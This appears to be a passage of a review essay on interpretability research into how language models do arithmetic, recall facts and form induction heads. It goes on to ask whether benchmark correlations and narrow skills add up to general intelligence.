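A sum of small contributions can still make an answer appear quite suddenly, because the model converts scores into probabilities with an exponential function. Suppose that the odds of the right answer are 1 to 1,000 without any rules, and that each rule adds 0.5 to the right answer's score, which multiplies the odds by 1.65. The probability of the right answer is then 5 percent with 8 rules, 52 percent with 14, and 96 percent with 20. The loss falls by nearly 0.5 with each of the early rules, so it improves steadily while accuracy is still close to zero.

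Nikankin and colleagues also tracked Pythia-6.9B during training. The model acquired its final heuristics gradually, with no sign that these had replaced an earlier mechanism. However, the analysis began with the first saved copy of the model that was already good at arithmetic, after 23,000 of 143,000 training steps. It therefore shows how the mechanism grew once the ability was present, but not whether the ability first appeared gradually or suddenly.

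### Addition as one procedure

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe a more unified method. They studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add two numbers below 100. All three models represent a number partly as a position on a line and partly as positions on four circles, with the positions repeating every 2, 5, 10 and 100 units. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, the shape of a coiled spring.

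Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, as in Nanda and colleagues' circuit for addition modulo 113. Take 36 + 59. On the circle for 10, 36 is six tenths of the way round and 59 is nine tenths. These add up to one and a half turns, which ends at 5, the last digit of 95. On the circle for 100, the sum ends at 95.

Kantamneni and Tegmark traced three stages in how GPT-J adds two numbers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the two numbers to the final position. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and neurons in layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into an answer. To check that GPT-J relies on this representation, they gave it a problem with a different first number, then replaced that number's hidden state with one calculated from their helix formula for the original number. At the layer where this worked best, the replacement raised the score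 of the original answer by 7.2 units, compared with 8.3 for the model's own hidden state and 3.1 for a formula using ordinary powers of the number.

Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the operation that combines two helices into one, and they acknowledge that a model may use this method together with others. The helix for the sum also mattered less in Llama 3.1 8B, the most accurate of the three models.

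The rules and the helix overlap. For example, a neuron that responds when a sum ends in 5 follows a narrow rule, but it also responds to a position on the circle for 10. Both groups studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and Nikankin and colleagues accept such repeating signals as part of the mechanism. The groups disagree about whether the neurons build a single representation of the sum in an organised sequence or each contribute separately to the answer. Replacing the activity of GPT-J's most important neurons with values from the helix formula kept only about three quarters of their performance, which leaves room for both views.

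*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic released in 2024, adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates that the sum is near 92, while another uses the 6 and the 9 to compute that the last digit is 5. Combining them gives 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one, which does not match the pathways they found.

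The part that adds a 6 and a 9 is a memorised entry in an addition table, but the model uses it in many settings. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in a table of astronomical observations, where adding a typical duration to a start time predicts the end time. It was also active in lists of references, where a journal's volume number and founding date determine the year of publication. Replacing it with the part for a 9 and a 9 changed one predicted year from 1995 to 1998. Narrow knowledge can therefore support a general ability if the model also detects the many situations where that knowledge applies. Researchers do not yet know how Claude 3.5 Haiku detects them.

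There is some evidence that larger models share more of their internal parts between tasks. Lindsey and colleagues translated paragraphs into French and Chinese and checked which features (patterns of activity that often correspond to recognisable concepts) were active in each version. Claude 3.5 Haiku used the same features in different languages more often than a smaller model did, especially for languages with different scripts. This result is relevant to why larger models might generalise better, but the study compared only two models, which may differ in more than size.

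### Recalling a fact from partial clues

*Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) found that recalling even one fact draws on several partly independent signals. The study mainly used Pythia-2.8b, with prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". The finding is relevant to the quantization model of Michaud and colleagues because facts look like the clearest case of all-or-nothing knowledge, and a single fact can be a quantum in that model.

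Some attention heads respond to the subject, the Colosseum, and raise the scores of words associated with it, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Other heads respond to the word "country" and raise the scores of many countries, including Italy and Spain. Mixed heads do both, and the blocks of neurons at the final position raise the scores of countries in general. "Italy" gets the highest score because all four sources raise it. The heads that respond to the subject do so whatever the question is, so they still raise the score of "basketball" when the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of".

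Chughtai and colleagues call a computation additive if several parts each raise the score of the right answer, differ in which other answers they favour, and together single out the right one. They illustrate this with a test for divisibility by 6. One part adds 1 if the number is even, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a constant subtracts 1.5. The total is 0.5 for 12, −0.5 for 8 or 9, and −1.5 for 7. Only a positive total means yes, so adding the two signals works like a logical AND. The definition excludes identical parts that only make the model more confident, so an additive computation is different from averaging.

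They suspect that models work this way because several short computations are easier to learn than one long chain. Small boosts to wrong answers also barely raise the loss once the right answer is far ahead. If the separate signals develop at different times, the loss on a fact could fall gradually even though each signal appears suddenly. That might be one reason the loss on most tokens falls over several model sizes in the Pythia family, but nobody has traced the signals across those sizes.

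Models that learn "A is B" from their training text often cannot complete "B is" with "A", a failure to generalize known as the reversal curse. The additive recall circuit offers a partial explanation, because it leads from a subject to its attributes, and strengthening it does not help the model get from an attribute back to the subject. Chughtai and colleagues tested only a small, handwritten set of facts, and only those for which the right answer was among the model's ten highest-scoring tokens, though the right answer usually ranked first.

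### Induction heads

Some parts of a language model form abruptly during training and give the model a measurable new ability. The standard example is the induction head, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. If "Captain Okoro" appears early in a text and the word "Captain" comes up again, an induction head raises the probability of "Okoro".

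After "Captain Okoro" appears in a text, a language model can predict "Okoro" the next time "Captain" appears. This takes two attention heads in different layers. The earlier head adds to each token a record of the token before it, so "Okoro" is marked as following "Captain". When "Captain" appears again, the later head, called an induction head, finds the token with that record and copies it as the prediction. The rule works for any pair of tokens, even random ones. It depends on synergy because neither head can carry it out alone. Attention-only models with a single layer do not form induction heads.

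Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 transformers during training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed during a short period early in training, and over the same period the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text (in-context learning). They measured this by the drop in loss from the 50th token of a passage to the 500th. Changing a model's design so that the heads formed at a different time shifted the improvement by the same amount, and removing the heads from small trained models greatly reduced in-context learning. The sudden change appears as a bump in the loss itself, so a scoring rule cannot account for it.

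*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) shows the same change more clearly in small transformers. The networks had to label a new item by matching it with one of the labelled examples in the prompt. At first, they learned only to guess between the two labels in the prompt. Their loss then dropped suddenly to almost zero as induction circuits formed, and accuracy reached 99.99 percent.

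How much induction heads explain in large models is less certain. Olsson and colleagues describe their evidence as strong and causal for small models that have only attention heads, but as medium and correlational for the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models. Their measure of in-context learning also covers all the ways earlier text helps a model predict later text, while Wei and colleagues mostly tested whether models can pick up a task from a few examples. Yin and Steinhardt later attributed that skill to different heads.

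The timing of the change turns out to be predictable. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, varied the batch size B, which is the number of text segments in each training step, and the context size C, which is the number of tokens in each segment. They found that

training tokens before induction heads form ≈ 574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

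With segments of 1,024 tokens, this comes to about 46 million tokens for batches of 16 and about 410 million for batches of 512. The predictions had a correlation of 0.986 with the observed values in models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. The researchers ran six of the settings with three seeds each and got similar results across seeds.

Model size made no significant difference to when induction heads formed. A two-layer model with 50 million parameters forms them at about the same point in training as a model more than a hundred times as large. If scale means the number of parameters, induction heads are not an emergent ability in the sense of Wei and colleagues, because small models form them too. They show that a mechanism can form abruptly inside a language model, but they don't explain why a large model can do something that a smaller one never learns.

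The training text matters more. Aoyama and colleagues found no induction heads when training segments had 16 tokens or fewer, and they suspect that such short segments contain too few repeated pairs of tokens. When they kept the length fixed and changed only the share of segments that contained a repeated pair, more repetition produced stronger heads. No heads formed at 30 percent, the lowest share they tried.

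Synergy may create such a mechanism and averaging may later make it more reliable. Peng and colleagues designed their tasks to imitate the second half of an induction head, in which the head finds a match and copies the information associated with it. One non-linear layer was enough to copy from a single match, but when the network had to combine two matches, each added layer reduced the error.

### What these methods can miss

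Methods for finding circuits favour large contributions over small ones. *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, introduced the technique used to analyse Claude 3.5 Haiku. It replaces a model's blocks of neurons with a more interpretable substitute that imitates them imperfectly, and maps how the substitute's features affect one another. The substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, and researchers made the maps readable by removing features with little influence on the answer. If thousands of features each contributed a little to a computation, this pruning could remove much of it from the map. Lindsey and colleagues report that the maps gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published cases come from these successes.

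The maps also take the attention patterns as given, so they do not explain why a head attends to one token rather than another. In the Colosseum example, that choice is a large part of the computation.

Experiments that remove parts of a model can underestimate a part's contribution when other parts compensate for its removal. Nikankin and colleagues give this as one reason why removing a single rule left accuracy fairly high. They also defined the types of rule themselves, from patterns that people can recognise, and they note that a model's own categories may differ.

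In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list instability across seeds among the failure modes of sparse autoencoders, a common tool for splitting a network's activity into features. If repeating the analysis with another seed produces different features, some of them may come from the tool rather than the model. Barez and colleagues also warn that partial or incorrect explanations can create false confidence, and that the gap between what models can do and what researchers understand about them may widen as models grow.

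For their studies of arithmetic, Nikankin and colleagues and Kantamneni and Tegmark chose models that represent each number of up to three digits as a single token. A model that reads one digit at a time may need a different method. All the models they examined could already add, and neither group compared the circuits in those models with the mechanisms in smaller models of the same family that can't. Their results therefore can't show what changes when the ability to do arithmetic first appears as models get larger.

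## Whether many separate skills amount to general intelligence

Researchers have found arithmetic rules, recall signals and induction heads inside language models, each of which helps with only some tasks. A single model may have all of them, along with many other skills. People disagree about whether such a collection could amount to general intelligence or whether general intelligence would require one general method. Much of the reasoning on this question comes from a century-old argument about human test scores.

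### One general method or many narrow ones

*Is General Intelligence "Compact"?*, a 2022 forum essay by DragonGod, presents two hypotheses about how a system could solve problems efficiently in many domains.

The compact hypothesis holds that some algorithms work well on most real-world problems and are not built from narrower ones. Improving such an algorithm would make a system that used it better at everything. Under the ensemble hypothesis, no such algorithm exists, or all of them are too slow to be practical, so a general problem-solver has to combine many narrow ones. Learning to predict the weather would then not improve its chess. General intelligence would be an accumulation of narrow skills, plus machinery to choose the right skill and combine the results. The idea that many contributions converge on something general is closer to the compact hypothesis.

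DragonGod leaned towards the ensemble hypothesis, mainly because of how the human brain works. Damage to one region of the visual cortex can leave people able to tell objects apart but not faces, and a much rarer condition does the reverse. Six-month-old babies distinguish monkey faces about as well as human ones, but by nine months they are better with human faces. There is also evidence against the hypothesis. In people born blind, the visual cortex takes over other tasks, such as reading braille, so the same tissue can learn quite different skills.

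The essay also appeals to the "no free lunch" theorems, which state that all search methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. Suppose the task is to predict the third symbol of a string of ones and zeros from the first two. If all eight strings are equally likely, every rule is right half the time. But if only 000, 010, 101 and 111 occur, a rule that repeats the first symbol is always right. The theorems rule out a universal method only in a world without patterns. DragonGod accepts this but suspects that the real world has too little exploitable structure for a single method to do well everywhere.

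One reader replied that a system might apply a single process to every task, rely on a fixed set of special-purpose processes, or, in between, have a general process that builds special-purpose ones as needed. The reader thought human intelligence was a mixture of the last two. Even a system with a single process would need specific knowledge, since learning about positions on a chessboard doesn't help with Go.

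The same reader doubted that more structure favours a single method. On a broad hill covered in random bumps, the best way to look for the highest point is to follow the general slope, even though the bumps leave little structure to exploit. A flat plain with a hundred tall spikes has far more structure to exploit, but a searcher has to find each spike separately. The world might have simple laws and still contain so much historical accident that the best approach is a general way of learning specialised methods.

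DragonGod answered that the ensemble hypothesis was meant to include this middle position, and that the practical difference is what transfers between domains. Improving a general learning process mostly makes a system faster at learning new domains rather than more accurate in domains it already knows.

Language models seem to fit the middle position at least partly. Induction heads apply one rule to any pair of tokens, so they are a small example of a general mechanism that adapts to new material. The narrow rules that some models use for arithmetic look more like an ensemble. Neither finding shows which type of mechanism accounts for most of a model's performance across the full range of tasks.

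Another reader asked why an AI system could not just learn every domain. If it could, a pure ensemble might be as useful as a compact intelligence on every familiar task, and the two would differ only on unfamiliar ones.

### How separate elements can produce a general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others, even very different ones. A standard way to summarise this pattern is principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for the most variation between people. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that this sum, the first principal component, typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variation in human scores. Psychologists call this component the general factor, or g.

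Spearman thought g reflected a real "mental energy", and others have attributed it to processing speed or a network of brain regions. Krakauer separates these causal claims from the statistical fact that scores on different mental tests rise and fall together. The distinction matters because a general factor can appear without any general cause, as Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916.

Suppose that there are 1,000 independent elements, which could be facts, habits or connections in the brain, and that each person has a random half of them. Each test draws on 500 elements chosen at random, and a person's score is the number of those elements they have. Any two tests share about 250 elements, so

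correlation = shared elements / elements per test = 250/500 = 0.5

With ten such tests, the first component accounts for (1 + 9 × 0.5)/10, or 55 percent, of the variation, which is within the human range. Yet no element is more general than any other, and the general factor only estimates how many of the 1,000 elements a person has.

One argument for a real general ability is that g comes out almost the same whichever tests psychologists use. Krakauer cites correlations above 0.95 between the general factors from independently constructed sets of tests. But the example also produces correlations this high. If two sets each contain 20 of its tests, and any two tests correlate at 0.5, the sets' average scores correlate at 0.5 × 20/(1 + 19 × 0.5), or about 0.95.

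Abilities can also become correlated by strengthening one another, as a larger vocabulary makes reading easier and reading enlarges the vocabulary. Savi, Marsman and van der Maas (2021), in *Evolving networks of human intelligence*, review this theory, which they call mutualism. In a simplified version with two abilities, let K₁ and K₂ be the levels each would reach alone, and let m be the boost that each gets from a unit of the other. The final levels are then

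x₁ = K₁ + m x₂ and x₂ = K₂ + m x₁

If K₁ and K₂ vary independently from person to person and by the same amount, the correlation between x₁ and x₂ is 2m/(1 + m²). A boost of 0.25 gives a correlation of 0.47, although the two abilities started out unrelated and nothing outside them affects both. Unlike Thomson's elements, these abilities help one another, so training in one would improve the other.

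A related theory by the same researchers, called wired intelligence, treats each person's mind as a growing network of facts and procedures that the person has either mastered or not. Two items can be connected only if they are both mastered or both not mastered. A child who memorises the answer to an addition problem gains an isolated item, whereas one who works it out by a procedure connects it to all the other problems that the procedure solves. Savi and colleagues report that abilities are positively correlated in any population of such networks. The model can also produce a widening gap between people with larger networks and those with smaller ones. Its main weakness is that it describes networks of a given size but not how they grow, although growth is central to the theory.

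Savi and colleagues point out that some network models are mathematically equivalent to models with a general factor, so researchers cannot always tell them apart using test scores taken at a single time. They favour networks partly because studies of development have begun to support mutualism over a single cause, and partly because genetics points to many small influences, with no single gene for intelligence found so far.

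Several ordinary causes can also act at once. Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* gives the example of physical strength. People with strong arms tend to have strong legs because age, testosterone and exercise affect all the muscles, so explaining the correlation doesn't require a separate substance called strength.

### One dimension in the scores of language models

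Language models' scores are even more closely correlated than people's. The research group Epoch AI compared how 17 standard AI tests, or benchmarks, rank the same models, and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two tests of mathematics, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) analysed 77 models from 21 families on eight benchmarks covering general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and several languages. The first principal component of the scores accounted for nearly 80 percent of the variation, and the first three together accounted for about 97 percent. The first was a weighted average of all the scores, the second emphasised mathematics and code, and the third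 mainly reflected programming.

Within each family, the first component rose in proportion to the logarithm of training computation. Families differed in how much computation they needed to reach a given level. Ruan and colleagues used the leading components in place of computation to predict other abilities:

log(error / (1 − error)) = β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α

Each S is a model's score on one of the components, and the β and α are constants fitted for each ability. The error therefore follows an S-shaped curve as these scores rise. When fitted only to models weaker than Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, the formula accurately predicted how stronger models would do on several tasks that researchers had called emergent. A model's scores on other tests can therefore predict an ability that looks unpredictable from its own flat scores.

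Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, compressed the results further. They fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks with a single number for each model's capability, C, and two numbers for each benchmark, its difficulty D and its slope a:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

In their results, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, 2.65. On a benchmark with a slope of 3 and a difficulty of 2, these values imply scores of 23 and 88 percent. With the same slope and a difficulty of 3, the scores would be 1 and 26 percent. Abilities can thus seem to appear at different times even if a single underlying capability rises steadily.

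The formula accounted for an average of 71 percent of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81 percent on those with more than 40. These figures measure how well one number predicts scores on particular benchmarks, so they are not directly comparable with the shares of variation from principal component analysis. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on a visual one, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite. Ho and colleagues say that one number can't fully describe what a model can do.

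The share of variation that the first dimension explains depends on the choice of benchmarks and models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounted for 75 percent of the variation across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which used only benchmarks created since 2023, the first component accounted for about half. Studies also differ in how many factors they find. The *ADELE technical blog* cites one that found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and another that found only one.

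### What the dimension measures

The example with 1,000 elements also applies to language models. If every benchmark drew on a random three quarters of a pool of independent skills, the correlations between benchmarks would all be about 0.75, and a single factor would account for 75 percent of the variation. A general reasoning ability would produce the same figure.

Language models' scores can also correlate across tests that don't overlap. In the quantization model of Michaud and colleagues, a larger network learns more quanta of every kind. If four models know 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent of the facts on a geography test, and the same percentages on a chemistry test, their scores correlate perfectly, even if no fact appears on both tests and learning one never helps with another. The dimension then measures how much each model has learned.

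Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tested how much of the general factor reflects model size. On 19 reasoning and language tasks from BIG-Bench, a dominant factor accounted for 72 percent of the variation the tasks shared. A curve based on the number of parameters predicted 47 percent of the differences between models on this factor. When Kearns removed the effect of size from each task's scores, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Size therefore explains only part of the general factor. The rest may still reflect scale, since models with the same number of parameters can be trained on very different amounts of data.

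Kearns also proposed a model in which the dominant factor disappears. It includes the number of parameters and assumes that scores follow an S-shaped curve as capability rises. This model produced two large factors, which accounted for 41 and 36 percent of the shared variation. The S-shaped curve alone was enough to cause the split, since the version without parameter counts gave 41 and 37 percent. Finding one large factor or two therefore depended on an assumption about how capability turns into a score.

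Later models are better at nearly everything, which would make their scores correlate even if the abilities had nothing else in common. Krakauer examined this in 19 models with results on the same five benchmarks. The first component accounted for 90 percent of the variation in scores, and for 77 percent after he removed the trend over time. The share was 92 percent among models released from March 2023 to March 2024 and 77 percent among those released in the following six months. Krakauer suggests that the general factor was strongest while every company was scaling up in the same way, and weakened when they began to specialise. Each period includes only seven models, so the evidence for this decline is tentative.

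He also subtracted the general factor and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, averaging −0.24. He interprets this as a trade-off in which gains in one ability come with losses in another. The average is weak evidence for a trade-off, because the subtraction produces it almost automatically. After the subtraction, a model's five scores must add up to about zero, so an above-average score on one benchmark requires below-average scores elsewhere. If the five benchmarks vary equally, the average correlation must be −1/4. The individual correlations are more informative. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science stayed positively correlated, as did school arithmetic and programming, which suggests two groups of related abilities.

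The article on "Claudiness" describes two worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers work on each one. The history of AI has examples of both. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and useless for anything else, whereas language models trained on ordinary web text overtook specialised systems on many language tasks.

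Epoch AI takes the second component in its data as slight evidence for the contingent world. Models that score high on it are good at carrying out tasks on a computer but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest were all Claude models, whose developer has concentrated on programming. If one ability were behind every skill, that effort should have improved mathematics as well. But the component is only borderline statistically significant. A better test would check whether scores still followed the general factor on an unusual task that no developer had prepared for. Such a task is hard to find, because outsiders rarely know what a model was trained on.

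All these methods measure only differences between models. If every model had the same general reasoning mechanism and they differed only in how many facts they knew, the mechanism would contribute nothing to the correlations. So neither a strong general factor nor a weak one would establish whether models contain a general mechanism.

### Similar representations in different models

Another possible sign of generality is that separately trained models may come to organise information in the same way. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed that as networks improve, their internal representations converge on a shared model of the world. They gave pictures to image models and the matching captions to language models, then checked whether the same items were close neighbours in both kinds of model. Better language models matched the image models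 more closely, but the agreement reached only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests that training on more tasks leaves fewer representations that work for all of them. This convergence would be stronger than averaging, because the variety of tasks would eliminate narrow solutions instead of cancelling their errors. Yet similar representations could also come from similar training data, including the same biases. Even if two models represent the same things as similar, they may use that information differently. A collection of narrow skills could rely on a shared representation just as well as a single general method could.

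### Emergent capability and emergent intelligence

Krakauer and colleagues argue that no range of abilities, however wide, is enough for intelligence. A calculator has many efficient procedures for arithmetic and far outperforms people at it, but it cannot detect that two procedures are alike or adapt one to a new purpose. They liken a mathematician to an analogy-making system with rather poor calculators attached.

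Krakauer and colleagues give the inverse-square law as an example of an intelligent concept. Under this law, doubling the distance from a source divides the strength of its effect by four. People who understand the law for gravity can apply it to electric forces and sound, so one compact idea replaces many separate facts. Krakauer and colleagues call this doing "more with less", whereas adding a new skill for every new problem is doing "more with more".

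They therefore distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence. A capability is emergent only if it relies on a compressed internal description of the kind their definition of emergence requires. Emergent intelligence requires a network to use such descriptions across a broad range of problems and to modify them easily as needed. They think language models show emergent capability at best, and that emergent intelligence remains unproven.

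The evidence Krakauer and colleagues discuss shows how demanding even the weaker standard is. A transformer that had seen only lists of legal moves in the board game Othello formed an internal representation of the board, which might count as an emergent capability. But later work suggested that the representation was a large collection of narrow rules, and Krakauer and colleagues think there is only weak evidence that the network relied on it. They also reject double descent as evidence of emergence, because it also occurs in simple regression. They find unpublished work on image networks more persuasive, in which the peak of double descent coincided with a reorganisation of the network's weights.

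The strongest contrast Krakauer and colleagues draw between people and language models is in learning from instruction. Monkeys and humans can both discover a hidden rule by trial and error, and both end up with a similar pattern of activity in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory. A person who is told the rule can form that pattern within minutes. Krakauer and colleagues say nobody has demonstrated this in a language model. Language models do change their behaviour as soon as they read an instruction, but it is not yet known whether the instruction creates the same internal structure that long training would.

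This definition is useful because it concerns mechanisms, which benchmark statistics cannot reveal, but it combines generality with efficiency. A system that solved new problems in every field would not count as intelligent if it needed a vast number of rules and a great deal of electricity, although it would have the broad competence that most people mean by general intelligence. Krakauer and colleagues concede that any elegant algorithm has a brute-force alternative that does the job. Their argument therefore limits conclusions about how a model works more than conclusions about what it can do.

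### Familiar skills on unfamiliar problems

Problems unlike those in the training text are a harder test of generality than most benchmarks, because a model cannot have memorised the answers. Krakauer and colleagues cite evidence that several abilities researchers had called emergent later turned out to be narrow or fragile. But they also cite evidence that networks trained on language have predicted how numerical systems will change over time, without further training for that task.

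Kearns also cites studies in which paraphrasing a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, drastically changed models' scores. A model that had learned a general method should handle both versions, so these results fit a collection of narrow skills better than a single general method. However, the studies date from 2024 and 2025 and do not show how fragile newer models are.
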